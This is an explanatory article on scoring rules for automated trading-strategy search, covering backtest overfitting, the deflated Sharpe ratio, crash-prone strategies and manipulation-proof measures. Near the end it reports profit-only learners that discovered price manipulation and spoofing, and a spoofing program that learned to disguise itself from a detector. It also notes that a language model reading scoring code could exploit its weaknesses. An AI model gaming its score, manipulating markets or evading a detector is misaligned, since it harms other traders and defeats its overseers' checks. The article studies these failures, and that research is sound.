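# Composite fitness functions for automated trading-strategy search

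## How a search scores trading strategies, and why the best score is inflated

A composite fitness function is a scoring rule that combines several measures of a trading strategy into one number, such as its return, statistical significance and risk. Programs that search for trading strategies use this number to decide which candidates to keep. A strategy is a complete set of instructions for buying and selling, such as owning a share whenever its average price over the last 10 days is above its average over the last 50. A program can generate thousands of variations on such a rule, test each on past prices and return the one with the highest score.

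The strategy a search selects depends on the scoring rule. If the rule counts only past profit, the winner is often a strategy that was lucky on those particular prices, or one that earned steadily by taking a risk that had not yet caused a loss. Composite scores are meant to screen out both. These scores and their alternatives all address, in some way, a statistical problem that arises whenever someone picks the best of many results.

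### The search loop

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated strategy search on Bitcoin prices, describes the search as a four-step loop. The program proposes a candidate, evaluates it automatically, selects it if it scores well, and evolves new candidates from those it has selected.

The evaluation is a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have traded on past data. If the moving-average rule buys at 100 and sells at 104, and the simulation charges 0.10 in costs, the backtest records a profit of 3.90. The fitness function, or objective, then gives each candidate a score, which the search uses to rank it. If the fitness function is total profit, a strategy that made 12% outranks one that made 9%, even if it had larger losses along the way.

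Search methods differ mostly in how they propose candidates. Parameter search keeps the form of the rule and tries different numbers in it. For example, 20 lengths for the short moving average and 50 for the long one give 1,000 candidates. Genetic programming also changes the form of the rule. It starts with a population of random programs, and in each generation it swaps parts between the better ones (crossover) and changes pieces at random (mutation). Reinforcement learning builds a candidate piece by piece and shifts its choices towards those that led to high scores. Language-model loops give the model the code and scores of earlier candidates and ask it to write better code.

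This can give a search a great deal of freedom. In *Evolving intraday foreign exchange trading strategies utilizing multiple instruments price series*, Cirillo, Lloyd and Nordin (2014) gave a genetic programming system five-minute prices of four currency pairs and let it combine them using arithmetic, sines and cosines, comparisons and if-then-else statements. Each evolved program returned a number between −100 and +100, which set the size and direction of a position in dollars against yen. In *AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026), a language model rewrites the strategies. It receives the two best and two worst strategies of the previous generation, with their scores, and must give a reason for each change before writing the new code.

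Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of programs that search for formulas to rank shares, put all these methods into a single expression:

Cₜ₊₁ = Sel( Cₜ ∪ V(Cₜ, Mₜ), F̂ₜ )

Here Cₜ is the set of candidates at step t, V is whatever operation generates new ones, Mₜ is the memory of earlier results, F̂ₜ is the fitness function and Sel is the selection step. The hat on F̂ marks it as an estimate, because the search is meant to find strategies that will do well in future but can only measure how they did in the past.

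### What a backtest measures

A backtest produces a series of returns, and most fitness functions start from a few summary statistics of that series. The most common is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the risk-free rate (what a government note pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that earns 8% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

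Analysts annualize the ratio to compare fast strategies with slow ones, multiplying the ratio per period by √q, where q is the number of periods in a year. With 252 trading days, a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05 becomes about 0.79. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), the source of much of the mathematics below, points out that this conversion treats returns as independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the standard deviation can mislead when returns are lopsided or include rare extreme values.

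Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in account value from a peak to a later low. An account that goes from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and finishes at 130 has a maximum drawdown of 30, or 25% of the peak. Maximum drawdown depends on the order of the returns. Shuffling the same daily returns can turn a shallow drawdown into a deep one, but it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

### Data the search has seen, and data it has not

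In-sample data are the data the search optimises on, and out-of-sample data are the data it never uses. With five years of prices, a researcher might optimise on the first four and test the chosen strategy on the fifth. If the strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in-sample and 0.3 out-of-sample, researchers would usually suspect overfitting, meaning that its settings match chance patterns in the first four years. One year is too short to prove this, as the arithmetic further on shows.

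Markets change, so a strategy that suited 2019 may not suit 2023. Walk-forward validation deals with this by repeatedly optimising on one period and testing on the next: optimise on 2018 to 2020 and test on 2021, then optimise on 2019 to 2021 and test on 2022, and so on. Together, the test years form one record in which every trade follows a rule the search had already fixed. The windows can be far shorter. Sharma and Shroff, whose strategies trade within the day, compared 13-day blocks with a 5-day window that slides forward one day at a time.

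A test period stays out-of-sample only as long as nobody selects on it. *AlgoEvolve* has an outer loop that evolves the prompt given to the language model, and it ranks the prompts by how their strategies score on the test window. That window is therefore selection data for the prompts, even though it is unseen data for the strategies. Cirillo and colleagues picked finalists either by their score on the training data alone or with an additional validation set, and report that both methods gave strategies that were profitable on unseen data. However, their headline figure of a 19% yearly return is for the strategy that did best out-of-sample, which nobody could have identified in advance.

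### The luck of the winner

Data snooping means trying many strategies on the same data and treating the best one as if it were the only one tried. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the example of a headache pill. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a useless pill effective. A company that tests 20 versions of a useless pill, differing only in colour, should expect about one to pass.

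For a strategy search, Yu and colleagues write the observed score of a candidate α as

F̂(α) = F*(α) + ε(α)

where F* is its true usefulness and ε is noise from the limited stretch of history. For a strategy that somebody picked without looking at the scores, ε is as likely to be negative as positive. The top of a ranking is different. Candidates get there by having a high F*, a high ε, or both, and when true skill is rare most of the difference between first place and the middle of the table can be ε.

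How large the winner's ε should be is a standard result about the maximum of random draws, which Bailey and colleagues brought to backtests in the 2014 paper. Take N strategies with no skill at all, whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected best score, in standard deviations, is approximately

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

N is the number of independent strategies tried. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of normal draws fall below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The constant e is 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is 0.5772. The formula is a weighted average of two thresholds. On average, one draw in N exceeds the first, and one in 2.718 × N exceeds the second. For N = 100, it gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about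 2.5.

To turn K(N) into a Sharpe ratio, we need the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, which is the typical size of its estimation error. For an annual ratio SR, estimated from y years of data with q returns a year, Bailey and colleagues give the variance as (1 + SR²/2q)/y. A strategy without skill has an SR of zero, so its standard error is 1/√y. This doesn't depend on q, so only more years of data reduce the noise, and switching from daily to hourly prices doesn't help.

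With five years of data the standard error is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The best of 100 worthless strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 × 0.45 = 1.1, and the best of 1,000 about 1.5.

| Worthless strategies tried (N) | K(N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
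| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.46 over five years would be impressive for a strategy specified in advance and tested once, since fewer than one in a thousand worthless strategies would score that high by chance. But if it is the best score from the moving-average search described earlier, which tried 1,000 combinations, it could be an ordinary result of having no skill. (Overlap between the combinations would somewhat lower the best score expected by chance.) The backtest is the same in both cases, so Bailey and colleagues insist that readers can't judge the risk of overfitting unless they are told the number of trials, N.

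The table also shows that most of the inflation comes from the early trials. With five years of data, going from 1 trial to 10 adds 0.70 to the expected best Sharpe ratio, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds less than 0.3. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 45 independent trials on five years of data, or only 7 on two years, are enough for an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1 even when every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero.

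Their demonstration uses monthly seasonal rules, which are popular with hedge funds. Each rule sets the business day of the month to enter, the number of days to hold, and the loss at which to exit early. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, so that no seasonal pattern existed, and tried 8,800 combinations of settings. The best rule bought on the 11th business day and held for four days, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test on that rule alone put the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The 2016 paper describes a public tool that repeats the exercise and then tests the best rule on a second series of random prices. In the example shown, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.59 on the first series to −0.18 on the second.

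The seasonal example also shows a limit of the formula. For 8,800 independent trials over four years, K(N) implies a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, well above the observed 1.27. This is probably because the trials overlap. A rule that buys on the 11th and holds for four days owns the asset on nearly the same days as one that holds for five, so their scores are correlated, and 8,800 settings amount to far fewer independent trials. Scores in an evolutionary search are also correlated, because each new candidate descends from an old one. K(N) with the raw count of trials is then closer to an upper bound on the best score expected from luck than an estimate of it. A better estimate requires working out how many independent trials the search was equivalent to.

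A held-back year of data gives an unbiased reading only if the researcher opens it once, for one finalist. If the reading disappoints and she returns to the search, the year becomes part of the selection. After 20 such rounds, the finalist that passes is the best of 20. Bailey and colleagues object to the hold-out method because it ignores how many trials came before.

Luck in the in-sample period can also reverse afterwards, rather than just fade to zero. In a further simulation, they forced every random walk to have the same overall mean and found that the better a walk did in its first half, the worse it did in its second. This is almost arithmetic, because with a fixed overall mean, an above-average first half requires a below-average second half. But they found the same pattern in series that drift slowly back towards a long-run level, and argue that crowded trades and economic cycles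 push real returns in this direction. Where that happens, picking the strategy with the best in-sample score is worse than picking one at random.

### Selection luck in recent searches

Language models make trials easy to run and easy to overlook. Gencay (2026) observes in *What survives honest evaluation?* that an agent working in a loop runs dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. His system therefore keeps a trial ledger, a record of every strategy the search evaluated, with its score. One run with the language model GPT-4.1, on five years of US share prices, reached 102 trials. The best strategy had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for buying and holding the shares.

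Gencay multiplied K(N) by the spread of the scores in the ledger and got a luck threshold of 1.21. That implies a spread of about 0.48, barely more than the 0.45 that pure noise would produce over five years. The winning strategy scored above the threshold, but not by enough to pass his test. Over the next four years, which the search had not used, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for buying and holding. The margin of error on the 0.18 runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy may have had a small edge, but four years of data are too few to tell.

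The same arithmetic can be applied to *AlgoEvolve*, which does not use it. *AlgoEvolve* reports an annualised Sharpe ratio of 5.60 for its best prompt in a 30-day evaluation, against a population mean of 1.21. Over 30 trading days, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 2.9, so the best prompt is about one and a half standard errors above the mean. That is roughly the lead we would expect by chance from the best of ten equally good prompts. Sharma and Shroff themselves caution that the 5.60 reflects selection and is not what an average deployed strategy would achieve.

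Some searches find more than luck. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that a search loop is a multiple-testing procedure, so they compare their results with those of a search that draws only noise. They treated each of 335 trials as a random draw around the starting strategy's simulated profit of $82,600, with a standard deviation of $17,200. The best of 335 such draws would make about $141,000. The winning strategy made $1.85 million on the data used to select it. In a later test period of 283 days, it made $724,000, while the starting strategy made $46,800. The winner's profit per day in the test period was about half of its profit per day on the selection data.

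This is good evidence that the winner had an edge inside the simulation, but it overstates what the search added. A strategy that takes positions ten times as large has roughly ten times the profit and ten times the noise, but the imaginary search keeps the noise fixed at its starting size. Sharpe ratios adjust for this, and they show more modest gains of between 0.6 and 1.8 on the test period across the four runs that optimised profit. The standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is about 1.1, although the comparison is a little more precise than that suggests because two strategies that trade the same days share some of their noise. A strategy can also overfit to the simulation's assumptions, which no count of trials would reveal. The simulation assumed that every order filled completely at its limit price, in the test period as well, so a strategy that profits from this assumption looks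 just as good on new data as on old.

Designers of these searches have responded in four ways. Some build a composite score, reasoning that a lucky strategy is less likely to look good on return, significance, consistency and downside risk all at once. Others keep the objectives separate and have the search return a range of strategies that balance them differently, which Yu and colleagues consider the more natural formulation. A third group makes the simulator more realistic by including proper trading costs and adverse selection, the tendency of a resting order to be filled just when the price is about to move against it. A fourth leaves the search unchanged and corrects the winner's score for the number of strategies tried. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) does this by estimating the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the best that luck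 alone would produce in that many trials.

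## What a search finds when it maximises profit or the Sharpe ratio alone

A high backtest score can mislead in two ways. A spurious strategy has no edge and ranks first only by luck. A ruinous strategy earned its backtest returns by accepting a small chance of a very large loss that did not occur in the sample.

A spurious strategy should earn about nothing on average before trading costs, while a ruinous one may do well for years, lead its owner to raise her stake, and then lose most of it in a month. Longer samples and an accurate count of trials help screen out spurious strategies, but they help screen out ruinous ones only if the sample includes a crash.

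### A losing strategy with an excellent record

Suppose a strategy gains 1% in an ordinary month but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its average monthly return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60%, or −0.22%. Over five years the most likely number of crashes is one, which would leave the owner with a total loss of about 28%.

The chance that 60 months contain no crash is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The table compares a crash-free record with one that contains a single crash, using an assumed risk-free rate of zero. Returns in ordinary months vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 1%, since without this variation the crash-free Sharpe ratio would be infinite.

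| | 60 months, no crash | 60 months, one crash | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a record | 30% | 36% | – |
| Mean monthly return | 1.00% | −0.02% | −0.22% |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.5 | 0.0 | −0.09 |
| t-statistic of the mean return | 7.7 | 0.0 | – |
| Monthly downside deviation (target zero) | 0.3% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Maximum drawdown | usually under 2% | about 60% | – |

The crash-free record looks excellent on every measure. Its t-statistic, the mean return divided by its standard error, is 7.7, and researchers often accept 2 as significant. Adding terms for significance, drawdown and downside deviation to the fitness function therefore raises the strategy's rank instead of exposing its crash risk, because every term uses the same 60 returns, which don't include the crash.

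A search also makes a crash-free record much more likely. If it tries ten strategies of this kind, and their crashes are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 97%. If it also tries 990 strategies that are worthless but harmless, the K(N) formula implies that the luckiest of those should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5. About three of the ten will show a ratio near 3.5 and take the top three places. If all ten depend on the same market, they crash together, so all ten lead the ranking in the 30% of samples without a crash. Correcting for the number of trials doesn't remove these crash-prone strategies, since even 10,000 worthless strategies should produce a best Sharpe ratio of only about 1.7. Holding back a year of data doesn't help much either, because a crash-prone strategy has a 78% chance of getting through a year without a crash.

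A search that maximises profit alone also favours larger positions, because profit grows with position size. On a crash-free record, the strategy makes about 80% in five years. With positions twice as large it makes about 225%, so the search selects the doubled version, which loses 120% of the account in its first crash. The Sharpe ratio is the same at either size, so maximising it neither favours nor penalises doubling the positions.

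Waiting for more data is rarely practical. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, shows that estimating a probability p with a standard error of s requires p(1 − p)/s² observations. For an event with a 5% chance each year, a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 years of data. In the example, the strategy would break even if the monthly chance of a crash were 1.64% instead of 2%. By Lo's formula, those two figures would be two standard errors apart only after about 6,000 months, or 500 years, of data.

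Sixty months without a crash are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a strategy with steady 1% gains is equally likely to be safe or to have the hidden crash. A safe strategy always produces a clean sixty-month record, and the dangerous one does so 30% of the time. After seeing a clean record, she should still put the chance of a hidden crash at 0.30/1.30, or 23%, by Bayes' rule.

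### Why the Sharpe ratio favours crashes

The Sharpe ratio favours returns of this shape even when the sample is unlimited, so missing data is only part of the trouble. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) begins with the opposite case, a superb strategy that scores poorly. Its hypothetical analyst always knows which firms in an industry will do better, buys the better half and bets against the worse half. On US shares from 1981 to 1999 she never has a losing year, and in a typical industry she makes about 64% a year. Yet in utilities her Sharpe ratio is just over 2.5, below the 3.5 of the losing strategy's clean record. Spreading her money over all the industries raises it only to 4.26.

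Her ratio is low because some years are much better than others, and the standard deviation counts a very good year as risk. She could raise it by giving up her best returns. Goetzmann and colleagues work out how far an ordinary manager with no skill can take this idea by trading options. If the market can end in any of several states, the excess return that maximises the Sharpe ratio is, in state i,

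xᵢ = x̄ + γ(1 − p̂ᵢ/pᵢ), with γ = x̄ / (Σ p̂ᵢ²/pᵢ − 1)

Here x̄ is the average excess return the manager aims for, pᵢ is the true probability of state i, and p̂ᵢ is its risk-neutral probability. Ignoring interest, p̂ᵢ is the price today of a claim that pays 1 in that state and nothing otherwise. The squared Sharpe ratio of the result is Σ p̂ᵢ²/pᵢ − 1.

Investors usually pay more than the fair price for claims that pay out in a crash, because that is when they most need the money. Suppose the probabilities of a strong market, a weak market and a crash are 50%, 45% and 5%, and the prices of claims that pay 1 in each case are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. For an average gain of 1%, the formula gives returns of 2.8% in a strong market, 1% in a weak one and −17.2% in a crash. The manager has sold crash insurance at twice its fair price and given up any unusually large gains. In practice, this means selling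 options that pay out only after large price moves.

This strategy has a positive average return, unlike the losing one above, and its high Sharpe ratio is real. An investor who knows about the crash may be content to hold it. But if the sample doesn't include the crash, a search that maximises only the Sharpe ratio cannot distinguish insurance sold at a good price from insurance sold too cheaply.

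Lo's best-known illustration is a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners. *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds* (Chan, Getmansky and colleagues, 2007) describes it in detail. In a simulation using actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999, the fund sold put options on the S&P 500 index of US shares. A put pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, here about 7% under the market, and the seller keeps the premium if it doesn't. The fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, against 0.98 for the index, and a total return of 2,721%, against 367%. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. According to Econbrowser, an economics blog, it had no losing year. The main warning in the summary statistics is the fund's worst month, a loss of 18.3%, about twice the index's worst.

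The fund's first trades could have ruined it. It had $10 million of capital and sold 2,300 option contracts, each covering 100 units of the index, for premiums of about $1.06 million. The fund would have to pay out if the index, then at 387, fell below 360. If the index had been 20% lower when the options expired, the fund would have lost about $10.5 million, more than its capital. US shares fell by about that much in one day in October 1987, but the backtest excludes that crash because it starts in 1992.

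Banning options from the search would not prevent it from finding a strategy that behaves like a sold put. Chan and colleagues describe a second version of the fund that holds only shares and borrowed money. It buys more shares as the price falls and sells them as the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the gains and losses of a sold put. Its monthly positions look like those of an ordinary contrarian investor. A search that can vary the size of its share positions could arrive at the same rule because the rule scores well.

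Goetzmann and colleagues also cite press reports of a real case. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its record appears to have come partly from selling put options, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

### A measure designed to resist manipulation

The same four economists (Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch) proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They had found that managers could game popular measures substantially even when trading was expensive. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists what they required of a better one. It must give a single number for ranking, and the number must depend on percentage returns, not on the size of the fund. A manager without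 information must not be able to raise it by departing from the benchmark, although one with information must. It must also be consistent with standard theory about how markets set prices. The measure that meets these conditions is

Θ̂ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) Σₜ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + r_fₜ)]^(1 − ρ) )

T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each period in years, rₜ is the strategy's return and r_fₜ is the risk-free rate. The user chooses ρ, which sets how strongly the measure penalises risk, and the economists used values from 2 to 4. A Θ̂ of 0.05 means the record was worth as much to the investor as a guaranteed annual return five percentage points above the risk-free rate.

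With ρ = 3, each month adds its growth factor raised to the power −2 to a sum, and a lower sum is better. A month with no change adds 1, a 1% gain adds 0.98, and a 60% loss adds 6.25. It takes about 270 months of 1% gains to offset that loss.

Each month also enters the sum separately, so past luck doesn't change what the next month's bet is worth. The Sharpe ratio lacks this property. In an example from Rácz, a manager who gets lucky early moves everything into risk-free assets, which preserves a high ratio for the rest of the period, even though his investors would be better off holding some risky assets. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* reports that managers who maximise the ratio over a short horizon cause significant losses for investors with a longer one.

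With ρ = 3, the measure gives the losing strategy a long-run value of about −49% a year. It gives about −40% for a 60-month record with one crash, which is far more severe than the Sharpe ratio's value of close to zero. For the crash-free record, however, it gives +12%. The measure therefore corrects the Sharpe ratio's preference for crash-prone strategies only when the data include a crash.

The manipulation-proof performance measure can penalise less extreme risks only slightly. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculated how the measure responds to skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. With ρ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, one extra unit of negative skewness raises the total penalty for risk by only about 3%. The effect grows with volatility and ρ. A search that uses this measure would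 therefore rank strategies with low measured volatility almost entirely by the mean and variance of their returns.

Rácz describes a companion statistic, the doubt ratio of Brown and colleagues (2010), which is used to flag suspiciously smooth returns. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose such a steady record, and is approximately 2x̄/s² + 1, where x̄ is the mean excess return and s² its variance. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those. The losing strategy's crash-free record has a doubt ratio of about 200, so the check would catch it. But if ordinary months varied by 2% instead of 1%, the doubt ratio would fall to about 50, which is not suspicious, and the Sharpe ratio would still be a very attractive 1.7.

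### Profit-only learners that discovered market manipulation

In a plain backtest, the strategy's orders don't affect prices. When a simulated market reacts to those orders, a search can also find ways to profit by moving prices. Two older experiments showed this with simple learning methods.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm with profit as its only fitness function. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The candidates traded in a simulated market with 900 artificial investors, who judged the share partly by its underlying value and partly by its recent trend. The algorithm ran for 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, which took 15 million simulations.

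The winning candidate pushed the price up with its own buying, waited while trend-followers carried it higher, then sold to them. Mizuta had given the algorithm no trading strategy, and he considers the result plain market manipulation. He then repeated the search without letting the candidate's trades affect the price, as in a backtest. This time the winner mostly bought while the share was below its underlying value, which is an ordinary investment strategy.

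Every candidate in Mizuta's experiment faced the same artificial investors with the same random numbers, so the winner was a memorised sequence of trades that could not be tested on new data. Mizuta ran the experiment only once, so it shows that such a search can arrive at manipulation, but not how often it would. As a remedy, Mizuta proposes that regulators could legally oblige the builders of trading systems to prevent manipulation.

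In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) studied spoofing, which US law defines as placing orders while intending to cancel them before execution. Spoofers typically do this to give a false impression of supply or demand. Byrd's trader used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. The trader's reward was the profit on each completed trade, less a small cost for every request to the exchange. It traded against about 1,000 simulated traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the orders waiting in the market.

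A version of the learner that could not cancel orders made an average of $405 a day. When Byrd let it place and cancel waiting orders, it made $61,764 in the configuration he used for his main comparison, and more with some other order sizes. Its behaviour scored an average of 0.755 on a separately trained spoofing detector, which rates sequences of 20 actions from 0 to 1. The learner also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when orders were filled before it could cancel them.

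To fix this, Byrd built the detector into the learning process in two ways. The first version multiplied the reward from a profitable trade by one minus the detector's rating. The second made the learner less likely to choose actions that the detector rated as suspicious. Both removed the catastrophic losses. The average rating fell to 0.072 and 0.043 respectively, and the learners still made about $20,000 and $22,000 a day.

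Byrd concludes that these learners had not learned to spoof, but his figures leave room for doubt. Spoofing harms the traders who watch waiting orders. Their average loss was about $1,800 against the learner that could not cancel orders, about $85,000 against the two guided learners, and $159,000 against a fixed spoofing rule. The guided learners may have found a legitimate way to profit from these traders, or a kind of spoofing the detector doesn't recognise. The ratings can't show which, because Byrd used the same detector to train the learners and to rate them. He acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. He also cites an experiment by Wang and Wellman (2020), in which a spoofing program trained against a detector learned to disguise its activity as ordinary market making.

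### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

These failures are cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Here the proxy measure is the backtest score, and the goal is lawful future profit without ruin. Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

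The spurious strategy is an example of the regressional type, where selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. If each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate of its true value, the expected highest score is at least the highest true value, and so at least the true value of whichever candidate the search picks.

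*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, describes this as the easiest type to correct for, using Bayes' rule. Suppose true Sharpe ratios vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and five years of data give a standard error of 0.45. The best estimate of a candidate's true ratio is then 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.45²), or 31%, of its observed ratio, so an observed 1.5 becomes about 0.46. But this calculation shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the losing strategy's 3.5 becomes 1.1 and still ranks first.

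The ruinous strategy is mainly a failure of the extremal type, in which strong selection leads to cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among strategies with roughly normal returns, a higher Sharpe ratio tends to mean a better strategy, but maximising it leads to strategies that sell insurance against crashes, for which the ratio is a poor guide. The failure is also partly regressional, because a crash-free record is partly luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the harm depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. When they are normally distributed, selecting on the proxy does little harm. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. The earlier example of ten dangerous strategies among 990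 harmless ones is similar, because three of the worst strategies have the three highest scores.

The manipulation that Mizuta and Byrd observed is also closest to the extremal type. Their profit figures were accurate inside the simulation, so more data would not have helped. Profit was an adequate proxy for lawful profit only while the learner could not manipulate the market.

Causal failures occur when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Steady returns often accompany good management, but a manager who stops investing after a lucky start gets steady returns without managing any better. In adversarial failures, somebody deliberately games the proxy. For example, a fund manager might sell puts because he knows clients rank funds by Sharpe ratio. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language-model training, judged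 the models it used too weak to do this, but expected that later systems might manage it. A language model that can read the scoring code could write strategies that exploit the code's weaknesses, whereas a genetic algorithm that swaps parts of trading rules has no access to the scoring formula.

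## Combining return, significance, consistency and risk in one score

A search selects only for what its fitness function measures, so a score based on profit alone does nothing to prevent large losses. The main argument for a composite score is that the score used to rank candidates should measure everything the designer wants to avoid.

Including drawdown in the score from the start of an evolutionary search lets lower-risk strategies survive the early generations, so later trials can improve them. If the search instead maximises profit and discards finalists with deep drawdowns only at the end, the filter may come too late. Suppose the program keeps the most profitable quarter of each generation as parents. After 30 generations, nearly every survivor may descend from candidates with large positions, so a drawdown filter could reject the whole population.

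How well a composite score screens out luck depends on how much its measures overlap. Each of the usual terms also rewards some unintended behaviour.

### What each term rewards

Excess return is a strategy's return minus that of a benchmark, usually buying and holding the same asset. Subtracting the benchmark removes the credit for a rising market. *FactorBench* (2026), a comparison of programs that search for share-ranking formulas, warns that its long-only portfolios are always fully invested, so a positive return alone is not evidence of skill.

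*Co-evolved Genetic Program for Stock Market Trading* (Nicholls, 2018) compared several fitness functions and chose compound excess return over buy-and-hold. Nicholls evolved rules for 13 Johannesburg shares, using prices from 2003 to 2008 and a realistic fee structure. After fees, the rules beat buy-and-hold significantly when the market was falling, but the single-population and competitively evolved rules showed no significant difference when it was rising. Part of the advantage may come from holding cash, since even a rule that leaves the market on random days tends to beat buy-and-hold when prices fall.

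The t-statistic penalises a high average that rests on few observations:

t = r̄ / (s/√n)

Here r̄ is the mean of n returns and s is their standard deviation. If every candidate has the same five years of data and r̄ is the return above the risk-free rate, t is the annual Sharpe ratio times √5. Then t ranks the candidates exactly as the Sharpe ratio does, so a score that includes both counts the same evidence twice.

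The t-statistic adds information when n differs between candidates, for example when n is the number of trades. But a strategy can then raise its t-statistic by splitting its orders. Thirty trades with an average return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2% give a t of 1.4. If the strategy splits each order into ten and the backtest counts each part as a trade, t rises to 4.3 while the profit stays the same.

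In his practitioner's guide *Evolving Trading Strategies With Genetic Programming*, Kostadinov suggests rewarding the number of trades directly. He found that searches that maximise total return often produce strategies that buy once and hold, or that trade a few times and happen to win. He warns that this reward favours short trades, so the backtest must include fees.

Consistency terms penalise strategies that owe their profit to one event. Kostadinov's example is a bet against US shares before 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.61% in a day. One such trade could offset years of small losses, but traders can't count on repeating it. Reliance on one trade would show up in the R² of the equity curve, which measures how closely the account value follows a straight line over time, and in the share of profitable months or years.

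However, R² measures smoothness, not profit, so an account that loses money at a perfectly steady rate has an R² of 1. Even a random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44, because its wandering often resembles a trend. The share of winning periods ignores the size of gains and losses, so the losing strategy in the previous section scores well on it.

Downside deviation counts only returns below a target τ:

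σ_d = √( (1/n) Σ min(rₜ − τ, 0)² )

The Sortino ratio is the mean return above the target divided by σ_d. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, it doesn't count unusually large gains as risk, but it gives an even greater advantage to a record without losses. The crash-free record in the previous section had a Sharpe ratio of 3.5, four times that of an ordinary strategy that averages 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 2%. If the target is zero and returns are roughly normal, its Sortino ratio is about 12.6, more than eight times the ordinary strategy's 1.5.

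Maximum drawdown measures a strategy's single worst decline. Jared Broad of QuantConnect, a platform for building trading algorithms, proposed a score that used both the Sortino ratio and return divided by maximum drawdown. He reasoned that downside deviation is an average, so it can hide one 50% loss in a strategy whose other 99% of trades are perfect. In that case the downside deviation σ_d is only 5% per trade, while the drawdown is 50%.

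Maximum drawdown is a noisy measure because it depends on one episode. It also tends to grow with the length of the record, which favours strategies that are rarely in the market. Return divided by drawdown ranks losing strategies in the wrong order. If two strategies each lose 10%, the one with a 40% drawdown scores −0.25, higher than the −1 scored by the one with a 10% drawdown.

Turnover measures how much of a portfolio changes hands. Yu and colleagues define it as half the sum of the absolute changes in portfolio weights, and subtract its cost from the return:

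R_net = R_gross − c × turnover

With a daily turnover of 20% and a cost c of 0.1%, trading costs about 5% a year. A turnover penalty therefore favours strategies with low trading costs, including ones that hardly trade.

QuantConnect's score instead rewarded turnover, because frequent trading gives more evidence that the owner's forecasts produced the returns. A user pointed out that an algorithm could hold an index fund, selling it and buying it back every day. Broad reported that a version of this scored 55 out of 100. The same user compared a day-trading strategy with a Sortino ratio of 0.35 to one that traded every two weeks and had a ratio of 2. The day-trading strategy scored higher, 0.55 to 0.52, because the formula multiplied the risk terms by turnover.

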